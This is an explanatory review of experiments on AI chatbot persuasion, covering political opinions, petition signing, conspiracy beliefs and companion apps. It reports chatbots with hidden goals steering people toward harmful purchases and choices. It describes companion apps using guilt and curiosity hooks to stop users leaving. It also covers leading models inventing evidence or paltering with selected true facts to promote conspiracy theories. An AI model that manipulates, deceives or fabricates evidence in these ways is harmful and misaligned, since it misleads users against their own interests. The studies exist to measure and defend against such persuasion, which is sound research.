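The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the claims, and an instruction to use facts also changes a chatbot's tone and the length of its messages. The later contest with expert debaters has the same limitation. The AI lost its lead when slowed to human speed, but slowing it reduced everything it wrote, not only its claims. Information density therefore predicts changes in opinion well and is probably one of their causes, but it has not explained what people do afterwards, such as whether they sign a petition.

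### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of claims were accurate. The ratings agreed well with the fact-checkers' ratings, but all the messages in that comparison came from the older GPT-4o, so the ratings may be less reliable for other models. GPT-4.5's accuracy under ordinary instructions also varied between experiments, from 70% in one to 82% in the next. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

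In those comparisons, several changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The information strategy lowered accuracy for every model in the table, and more than half of Grok-3's claims under that strategy were rated inaccurate. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Reward-model selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by about 5 points but barely affected persuasion.

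Among the models with identical chat training, the bigger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. So a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, even though the quickest ways to increase persuasion in this study usually reduced accuracy.

The evidence suggests that chatbots' false claims are a side effect of making so many claims, and don't themselves make the chatbots more persuasive. When researchers told one Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction reduced accuracy by only 2.5 points. But across the whole study, chatbots that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims, and in some experiments they were less persuasive. A chatbot pressed for 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of true ones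 that help its case.

Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive. These conversations had an actual effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among participants who had disagreed at the start, the effect of the 500 conversations was 26.1 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, so a participant would have read roughly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

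### Personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots became only slightly more persuasive when they used personal data to tailor their arguments to each individual, a practice that worries many people. In the first experiment, they gave some chatbots the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the later experiments, they added details such as age, gender, education and party, and used them both in training and in choosing replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

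A well-known earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans took part in short, structured debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

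The same result also appears as an 81.2% increase in the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent. If GPT-4 and people were equally persuasive, the odds would be 1 to 1. An 81.2% increase makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4% (1.812 / 2.812), with a margin of error from about 56% to 72%. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different and much stronger claim.

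The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots that had personal details with chatbots that didn't. The 64.4% figure comes from comparing human debaters with a chatbot that had personal details, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without those details.

GPT-4 without personal details also did better than people, according to the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). That lead was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31), meaning that a lead of this size would often appear by chance. A significant result and a non-significant one may not differ much from each other, so these results alone don't show that the personal details made the difference. Showing that requires a direct comparison of the two versions of GPT-4.

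The experiment by Salvi and colleagues was too small to measure precisely how much personal details add. If participants were evenly divided, about 225 people debated each version. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error on the difference between versions would be nearly 5 points either way, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting views. An effect of 0.43 points would be too small to detect. The British study is therefore the better guide to the effect of personal details, and the small effect it found is compatible with Salvi and colleagues' result.

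The format may also have mattered. In an open conversation, a chatbot can learn about people from what they write, so a list of personal details may add little. A short, structured debate gives it less opportunity to do this, so the same list could be more useful. Neither study tested this explanation. Both also used only basic survey information, so their results don't show how persuasive a chatbot could be with the far greater information it would have after talking to someone for months.

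### Arguing back

How persuasive a chatbot is also depends on how people respond to it. In a series of studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

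Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its programming fixes its position. When another person disagrees with us, we often defend our view partly to change theirs, and doing so reminds us of our reasons for holding it. Someone who doesn't bother to argue may never think of those reasons.

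The same model wrote the replies in both groups, so better facts or faster typing can't explain the difference. The evidence that people were easier to persuade because they argued less is weaker. The researchers randomly assigned what people believed about their partner but not how much they argued, and people who are already starting to agree with a view will argue against it less.

It is also unclear how far this applies to politics. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, but they may defend their views on immigration or taxes whether they are arguing with a person or an AI. The results of Liu and colleagues' quiz also point in a different direction, since people became more resistant to Claude after catching it in a wrong answer. If Tomaino's finding holds for political topics, telling people they are talking to an AI could make them easier to persuade.

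## From opinions to actions: petitions, donations and manipulated choices

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the opinions people report. The two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026, also measured what people did. Their 14,779 British participants could sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2025 British study of 707 issues.

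In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned every participant to one of eight petitions run by campaign groups, on topics including nuclear weapons, facial recognition, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of breeding pigs. A leading model tried to persuade participants to sign in a conversation that lasted seven minutes on average, while an active control group discussed a neutral topic. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on the petition page and agree to receive updates from the campaign group. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted them as having signed only if they completed every step.

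The persuasive chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). The researchers changed most of the models, two of the petitions and most of the instructions in between, so the increase can't be attributed to any one change. Better instructions probably don't explain all of it, because the instruction to give facts about the issue was used in both experiments and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to about 16.

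The first experiment included three other actions. Participants received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and persuaded participants gave on average 8 pence more to the campaign group than the control group did. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with the campaign group when they could redirect it to another charity. The weakest effect was on a tedious task in which each click raised 3 pence for the cause, up to a limit of 100 clicks. Persuaded participants made 2.3 more clicks on average, and this difference was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

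### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The main finding is that the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The researchers calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing for each of the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would mean they rose in perfect step and 0 that they were unrelated. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

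These correlations compare chatbots rather than people, so a person's opinion may still be related to whether they sign. They are also imprecise. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5, and with only eight strategies, almost 0.8.

The results for information are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, chatbots told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for chatbots with other persuasive instructions. But the two groups of chatbots increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). Chatbots that participants rated as teaching them more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but they were no better at getting people to sign (−0.15). Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment. Information density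 predicted changes of opinion well in the 2025 study, but it therefore seems to be a poor guide to what people will do.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, most of them drawn from psychological research on how to turn intentions into actions.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Increase in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven strategies | 23.7 pp |
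| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine regretting having done nothing | 16.2–20.6 pp |
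| Information on impact | Show what individual actions achieve | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Information on the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 pp |

Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective of the eight at gaining signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, so information does get people to act, but it has no advantage over the alternatives. The combined strategy beat the best single one by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

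The strategies differed far more in their effects on support for the petition, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD, so some chatbots gained many signatures while barely changing opinions. Perhaps strategy matters less than having someone's attention for several minutes and encouraging them to sign. The control group had no conversation about the petition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skilled persuasion from the effect of simply discussing the cause.

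Some people may act without changing their minds because they already agreed. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers separated participants who already agreed strongly with the petition from everyone else. The effects on attitudes were mainly among non-supporters, while the effects on signing were mainly among supporters. Someone who already objects to factory farming may not need convincing, but may never have signed anything about it. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes barely moved only because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

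If the pattern holds, a campaign should use its chatbot to seek signatures from people who already agree with it, and give opponents facts to win them over. A study that measures only attitudes would almost entirely miss the chatbot's effect on whether people who already agree sign.

Signing a petition, however, took these paid participants only a little time and meant receiving some future emails. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to more consequential behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

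### Advice with a hidden goal

The petition chatbots concealed their aim, but few people would be harmed by signing a petition they agree with. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots whose hidden goals conflicted with the user's interests. Their 233 participants, about half Chinese speakers and half English speakers, each considered three hypothetical problems. Some considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and the others considered emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend.

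Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that looked like a scam, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees. The harmful responses to emotional difficulties were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

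All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, but the researchers gave them different instructions:

- The neutral agent had to give unbiased help that served the user.
- The manipulative agent had to steer the user towards one particular harmful option. Its instructions promised 100 points for success, 50 if the user chose another harmful option, and none if the user chose the good one. They also told it to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and the weaknesses associated with their personality.
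- The strategy-enhanced agent had the same goal and points, plus a list of manipulation tactics such as flattery, guilt, false urgency and invented evidence.

The researchers then compared each person's favourite option before and after the conversation.

| Change of favourite | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Strategy-enhanced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
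| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The table here follows the detailed results.)

These differences are large for such a small study. The percentages count decisions, and each person made three, so the evidence is weaker than if 699 different people had each made one. But the effect remained clear in an analysis that allowed for this. A switch from one harmful option to another also counts as a harmful change, so not everyone in the first and third rows had started with the good option.

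The study compared good advice with bad advice, and people followed both. The neutral agent moved many participants to the good option, which suggests that they trusted the chatbot whether its advice was good or bad. A group with no adviser would have shown how much harm the manipulative agents did on their own. Participants were choosing for an imaginary user, so they had less reason to be careful than someone spending their own money.

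Sabour and colleagues conclude that an agent with a hidden goal can manipulate people without sophisticated tactics. Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices. But the agent without the list already had the user's personality scores and instructions to think about their weaknesses, and it may have flattered or pressured people anyway. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the two agents.

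Most participants described the manipulative agents as helpful. For purchases, 13% of those who talked to the manipulative agent and 29% of those who talked to the strategy-enhanced one said it seemed to be trying to influence them. The strategy-enhanced agent's tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more effective. More participants may have noticed the manipulation than these figures show, because the researchers never asked about it directly.

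### Manipulative tactics and their results

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined hidden goals and manipulative tactics in a much larger sample of 10,101 people, with nine experiments across the UK, the US and India. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro and expanded on tests from the company's safety report on that model. One version of the model had a covert goal but was told not to deceive people or make things up. Another was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. The comparison group read information cards that favoured one side.

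Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. They could then act on their conclusions, for example by agreeing to sign a petition, donating part of their bonus, investing a separate bonus of about £1, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations behind the petitions, but participants learned this only at the end.

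The percentages below come from the study's counts. The rows on changed preferences include only people who had started on the other side.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot with hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
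| Investment: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Where the chatbots did better than the cards, they changed preferences much more than they changed what people did with their money. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance. The increase in petition signing is partly a result of how the researchers measured it. Participants saw a petition for whichever side they ended up on, and a signature counted only if it matched the side the chatbot or cards had argued for. So when more people changed sides, more signatures counted, even if nobody had become more willing to sign.

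The researchers had an AI judge check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the one with only a hidden goal. These rates are approximate, since the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

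The chatbot told to manipulate did so more than three times as often as the other, but this made little difference to the results on policy. This supports Sabour and colleagues' view that the goal matters more than the tactics. The health results count against that view, because the chatbot told to manipulate changed 55% of preferences, while the other changed only 41%, fewer than the cards did. Tactics can therefore matter, at least where the chatbot is otherwise unconvincing. Participants rated the health chatbots as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on medical subjects made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

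Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit to an action on policy and health, although their existing views strengthened less. The comparison between countries includes people who only read the cards, so what looks like another split between attitudes and behaviour may only reflect differences in how readily people in each country sign petitions and donate.

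Participants in these experiments and in the petition study could give away at most about £4 of their own bonus. A similarly small amount, £1, was at stake in the charity contest with professional canvassers. Ethics rules prevent researchers from causing participants serious losses, so experiments like these are unlikely to show directly whether a chatbot could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

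### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. On the three services the researchers examined, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in 11% to 23% of conversations, and did so more often in long conversations.

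The researchers tested six popular apps, saying goodbye to each 200 times, each time after a short conversation. Across five of them (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai), 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did so. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot sounded hurt, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

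GPT-4o played the user and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The audit therefore shows how the apps respond, not how often actual users get such replies. It also doesn't establish that the companies designed the behaviour. On several apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create many of these and may have written some to be possessive.

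To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five messages kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The most effective was a hook that made them curious: "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average and sent another 3.6 messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after the farewell. The other four tactics held people for 42 to 63 seconds. The hook increased the time people stayed about sixfold, or by 82 seconds, a smaller effect than the paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement suggests.

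People seemed to stay for reasons other than enjoyment. Those who received the hook were more curious, and those who received the other messages often replied in annoyance. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, the participant again said that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants were polite about it. One told a chatbot that pleaded with them that it had been "more than enough". Many people were evidently as polite to the chatbot as they would be to a person, which gave it another chance to keep them talking.

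A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long acquaintance. Guilt might depend on one, since people have little reason to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they met fifteen minutes ago. These experiments can't show how a plea not to leave would affect someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

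Apps that use the cruder tactics may lose users. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 when the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. For the curiosity hook it was 43, even though people recognised the hook as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The hook, which held people longest, was thus also the tactic least likely to drive them away. But each participant saw it only once, while a regular user may say goodbye every evening. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether the hook stops working once users learn that nothing interesting follows it, or whether staying a little longer becomes a habit.

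## Talking people out of conspiracy theories and into them

Conspiracy theories explain events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Many psychologists doubted that facts could change believers' minds, because the beliefs seemed to satisfy a need for certainty, control or belonging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed that earlier attempts had failed because their facts were too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's.

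The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then discussed the theory with the model, which had their evidence and rating and was instructed to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic.

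In two experiments, people who discussed their conspiracy theory lost about 20% of their initial belief in it. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the conversation in the first experiment, 27% of them rated the theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

The effect also lasted. Participants' ratings in the first experiment had not changed significantly when the researchers contacted them again ten days and two months after the conversation. In the British study of political issues, by contrast, most of GPT-4o's effect had disappeared after a month. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that people who learn that a piece of evidence is wrong have little reason to believe it again, whereas political arguments keep coming from both sides.

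People were harder to persuade when the theory mattered more to them. Among those who called it extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by only 5.8 points, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 11. The model seems to have persuaded people honestly. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims they checked as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

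Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the study's researchers had not screened participants exactly as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Belief still fell by about 20%. The detailed figures given here come from the original paper. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

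### Why debunking works

The original conversations were personal, polite, long and full of facts, and any of these features might have changed people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 conspiracy believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
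| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 points |

Only removing the facts and arguments made a clear difference. Without them, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories and on the harm conspiracy theories do. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so length or politeness may still have smaller effects.

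A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons for believing reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else. Most of the effect therefore comes from addressing the person's own reasons, and going back and forth adds little.

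The effect also doesn't depend much on the answer coming from an AI. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but those with little trust still changed their minds substantially. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 955 people, found that debunking also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. A well-informed person might do as well as a chatbot, but few people know enough about every theory a believer might bring up.

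### Prejudice, elections and breaking news

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test because they are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories. Their study, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, is from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Some participants discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it. Others talked to the model about working from home, or only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

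The debunking conversation reduced belief substantially more than either alternative did. Participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably. Correcting a false belief may weaken the prejudice that goes with it, although a more favourable survey answer does not show that participants would treat Jewish people better. The comparison with the bare warning shows that people needed reasons and did not simply respond to disapproval.

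Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested the approach on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Conversations with the chatbot reduced this belief whether it tailored its arguments to the person's information or to their values. People with the strongest belief in fraud changed their minds most.

Chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even just after an event, when there are few facts to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another just after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a chatbot lowered belief by about seven points compared with a control group and about six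 points compared with a list of the known facts.

After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot more often stressed how little anyone knew and asked people what would count as evidence. So it can weaken a theory by pointing out missing evidence as well as by supplying evidence against it. It is doubtful whether this makes people more careful about the next theory. Participants who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less suspicious about a second attempt two months later, but those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less inclined than others to see a conspiracy behind an attack on a Michigan church.

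### Using the same method to mislead

If a chatbot can use facts to talk people out of a false belief, it might also talk them into one by answering their doubts with claims that only look factual. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covers only the first three studies, with 2,724 people.

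Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they half believed it. The researchers kept only people whose belief rating was between 25 and 75, so that it could rise or fall. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the studies, both chatbots were allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check later classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

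The first study used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained so that it almost never refused. Average belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot debunked it. The difference in size between these two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, but the safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief in it by 11.9 points, while debunking lowered belief by 12.9.

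One participant in this study was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft, known as "chemtrails", to control people's behaviour, and initially rated their belief at 49. After GPT-4o endorsed the theory and made up evidence for it, the participant began calling for people to stand up to those in power, and their rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims and explained that the trails are ordinary condensation. Within a few minutes, the rating had dropped to 10, lower than at the start.

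This case shows how far one person can move, but it is extreme. In the first study, only 7% of the people who heard arguments for a theory moved by 40 points or more.

### Large shifts and flattering ratings

Debunking was more likely to produce such large shifts. In the first study, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, largely giving it up. Promotion persuaded more people, but more often by a small amount, leaving them thinking that a theory might have something to it. The same pattern appeared in the fourth study. Averages don't show this difference, which matters if people act on a conspiracy theory only once they are nearly certain.

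People nevertheless preferred the chatbot that misled them. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how much new information it had given them, they rated it 6.2, compared with 5.1 for the debunking chatbot. They also thought its arguments were stronger and found it more collaborative, and they considered the two about equally unbiased. Talking to either chatbot increased participants' trust in AI, but talking to the misleading one increased it slightly more. (One sentence in the paper, about all four studies together, says that the debunking chatbot received the higher ratings, but this contradicts the separate results and the paper's own conclusions.)

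Costello and colleagues suggest this was because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading chatbot agreed with their suspicions and the debunking one challenged them. Unfamiliar claims may also seem more informative than an official account people have heard before. Users' ratings are a poor way to detect a chatbot that misleads people, and training a model on them could even make it more likely to mislead.

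Some people were much easier to persuade than others. People who trusted AI more were easier to talk both into and out of conspiracy theories, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political views, age and religiosity made no reliable difference.

### Corrective conversations

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the beliefs the chatbot had promoted before letting participants leave. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full earlier conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, and it rebutted the false claims one by one.

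In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. The researchers conclude that the correction "more than undid" the damage, which is true compared with people's initial beliefs. But debunking the theory from the beginning had lowered belief by 12 or 13 points, so people who were first misled and then corrected still believed the theory more than people who had heard only the case against it. Part of the misleading conversation's effect may have survived, or the correction may have been weaker because it focused on particular false claims instead of the whole theory.

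These were also ideal conditions for a correction. Participants received it immediately and had to acknowledge that they had probably been exposed to false claims, and the correcting model had access to exactly what the first model had told them. A person misled by a chatbot at home may never learn of it, and a fact-checker won't have a transcript of the conversation. The studies don't show how long an uncorrected belief would last, because every participant received the correction.

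### Telling the model to be accurate

The third study tested a way to prevent the damage. The researchers no longer allowed the ordinary GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use "accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued. The table shows the results of the first three studies. A claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
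|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | 4.55 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by almost two thirds but barely affected debunking, because the ordinary model had made few false claims when debunking, even with permission to lie.

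The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not. It often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, the model still argued for the theory but was only 64% as effective as the ordinary version, which implies that belief rose by seven to eight points. The paper's discussion attributes the improvement mainly to the model's failure to promote the theory, but these figures imply that weaker arguments account for at least half of it.

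The remaining rise is evidence that a model can mislead people with selected true facts, which researchers call paltering. It can leave out the context that explains a suspicious fact, or place two true claims side by side so that they suggest a connection. In the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory still raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the average one. In the third study, the most accurate quarter raised it by 5 points.

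A true fact about a real government cover-up, for example, can make an invented one seem more plausible. Checking each claim separately won't catch this, because each claim is true. A safeguard would have to judge whether the whole argument leaves a person with a false belief, which is much harder. In the third study, GPT-4o sometimes did something like this when it abandoned the theory, but it usually found true things to say in the theory's favour.

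The accuracy instruction also protects only people whose chatbot has it. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out, and Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not a defence against determined misuse. To stop such a person, developers would have to build the same tendency towards accuracy into the model itself.

### Four newer models

The fourth study, with 1,272 participants, suggests that this is possible but uncommon. It used four leading models with their normal safeguards and again gave them permission to invent evidence. Three of them promoted conspiracy theories readily:

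| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory as told | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

These models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had. They also wrote about twice as much per conversation, which may be part of the reason. Claude raised belief the most of the three while making the fewest false claims, so making more false claims did not make a model more persuasive, although the models differ in many other ways.

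When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 did so in 21.4% of conversations, although the paper's abstract says it "almost entirely refused." It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. The paper includes no explanation from OpenAI of how it achieved this resistance, and the study can't show which part of the model's training was responsible.

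### What people would post

Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth study also imagined writing a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers counted a post as shared if the rating was above 50.

After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. The share who would publish a supportive post rose by 4 to 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories, that share fell by 20.8 points.

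When the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did. The paper also gives a ratio of 28 to 1, but this is a less fair comparison of the two kinds of argument because it includes GPT-5.2's attempts at promotion, most of which were really debunking.

Perhaps people will consider a strange idea privately but worry about looking foolish if they repeat it. Debunking reduced people's willingness to share a theory even when it had not changed their belief, which fits this explanation. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs from a chatbot would spread less easily than corrections. But these were imaginary posts written for a survey, and people might be less cautious among friends who already share their suspicions.

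### Does truth have an advantage?

These results give only limited support to some researchers' hope that accurate arguments will be more persuasive because more and better evidence supports them. On average, a model allowed to lie was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. People can check very little during a conversation, so a made-up fact can persuade them as a real one would. Debunking did better in the large shifts in belief and the imagined posts, and it had a clear advantage once the model had to be accurate.

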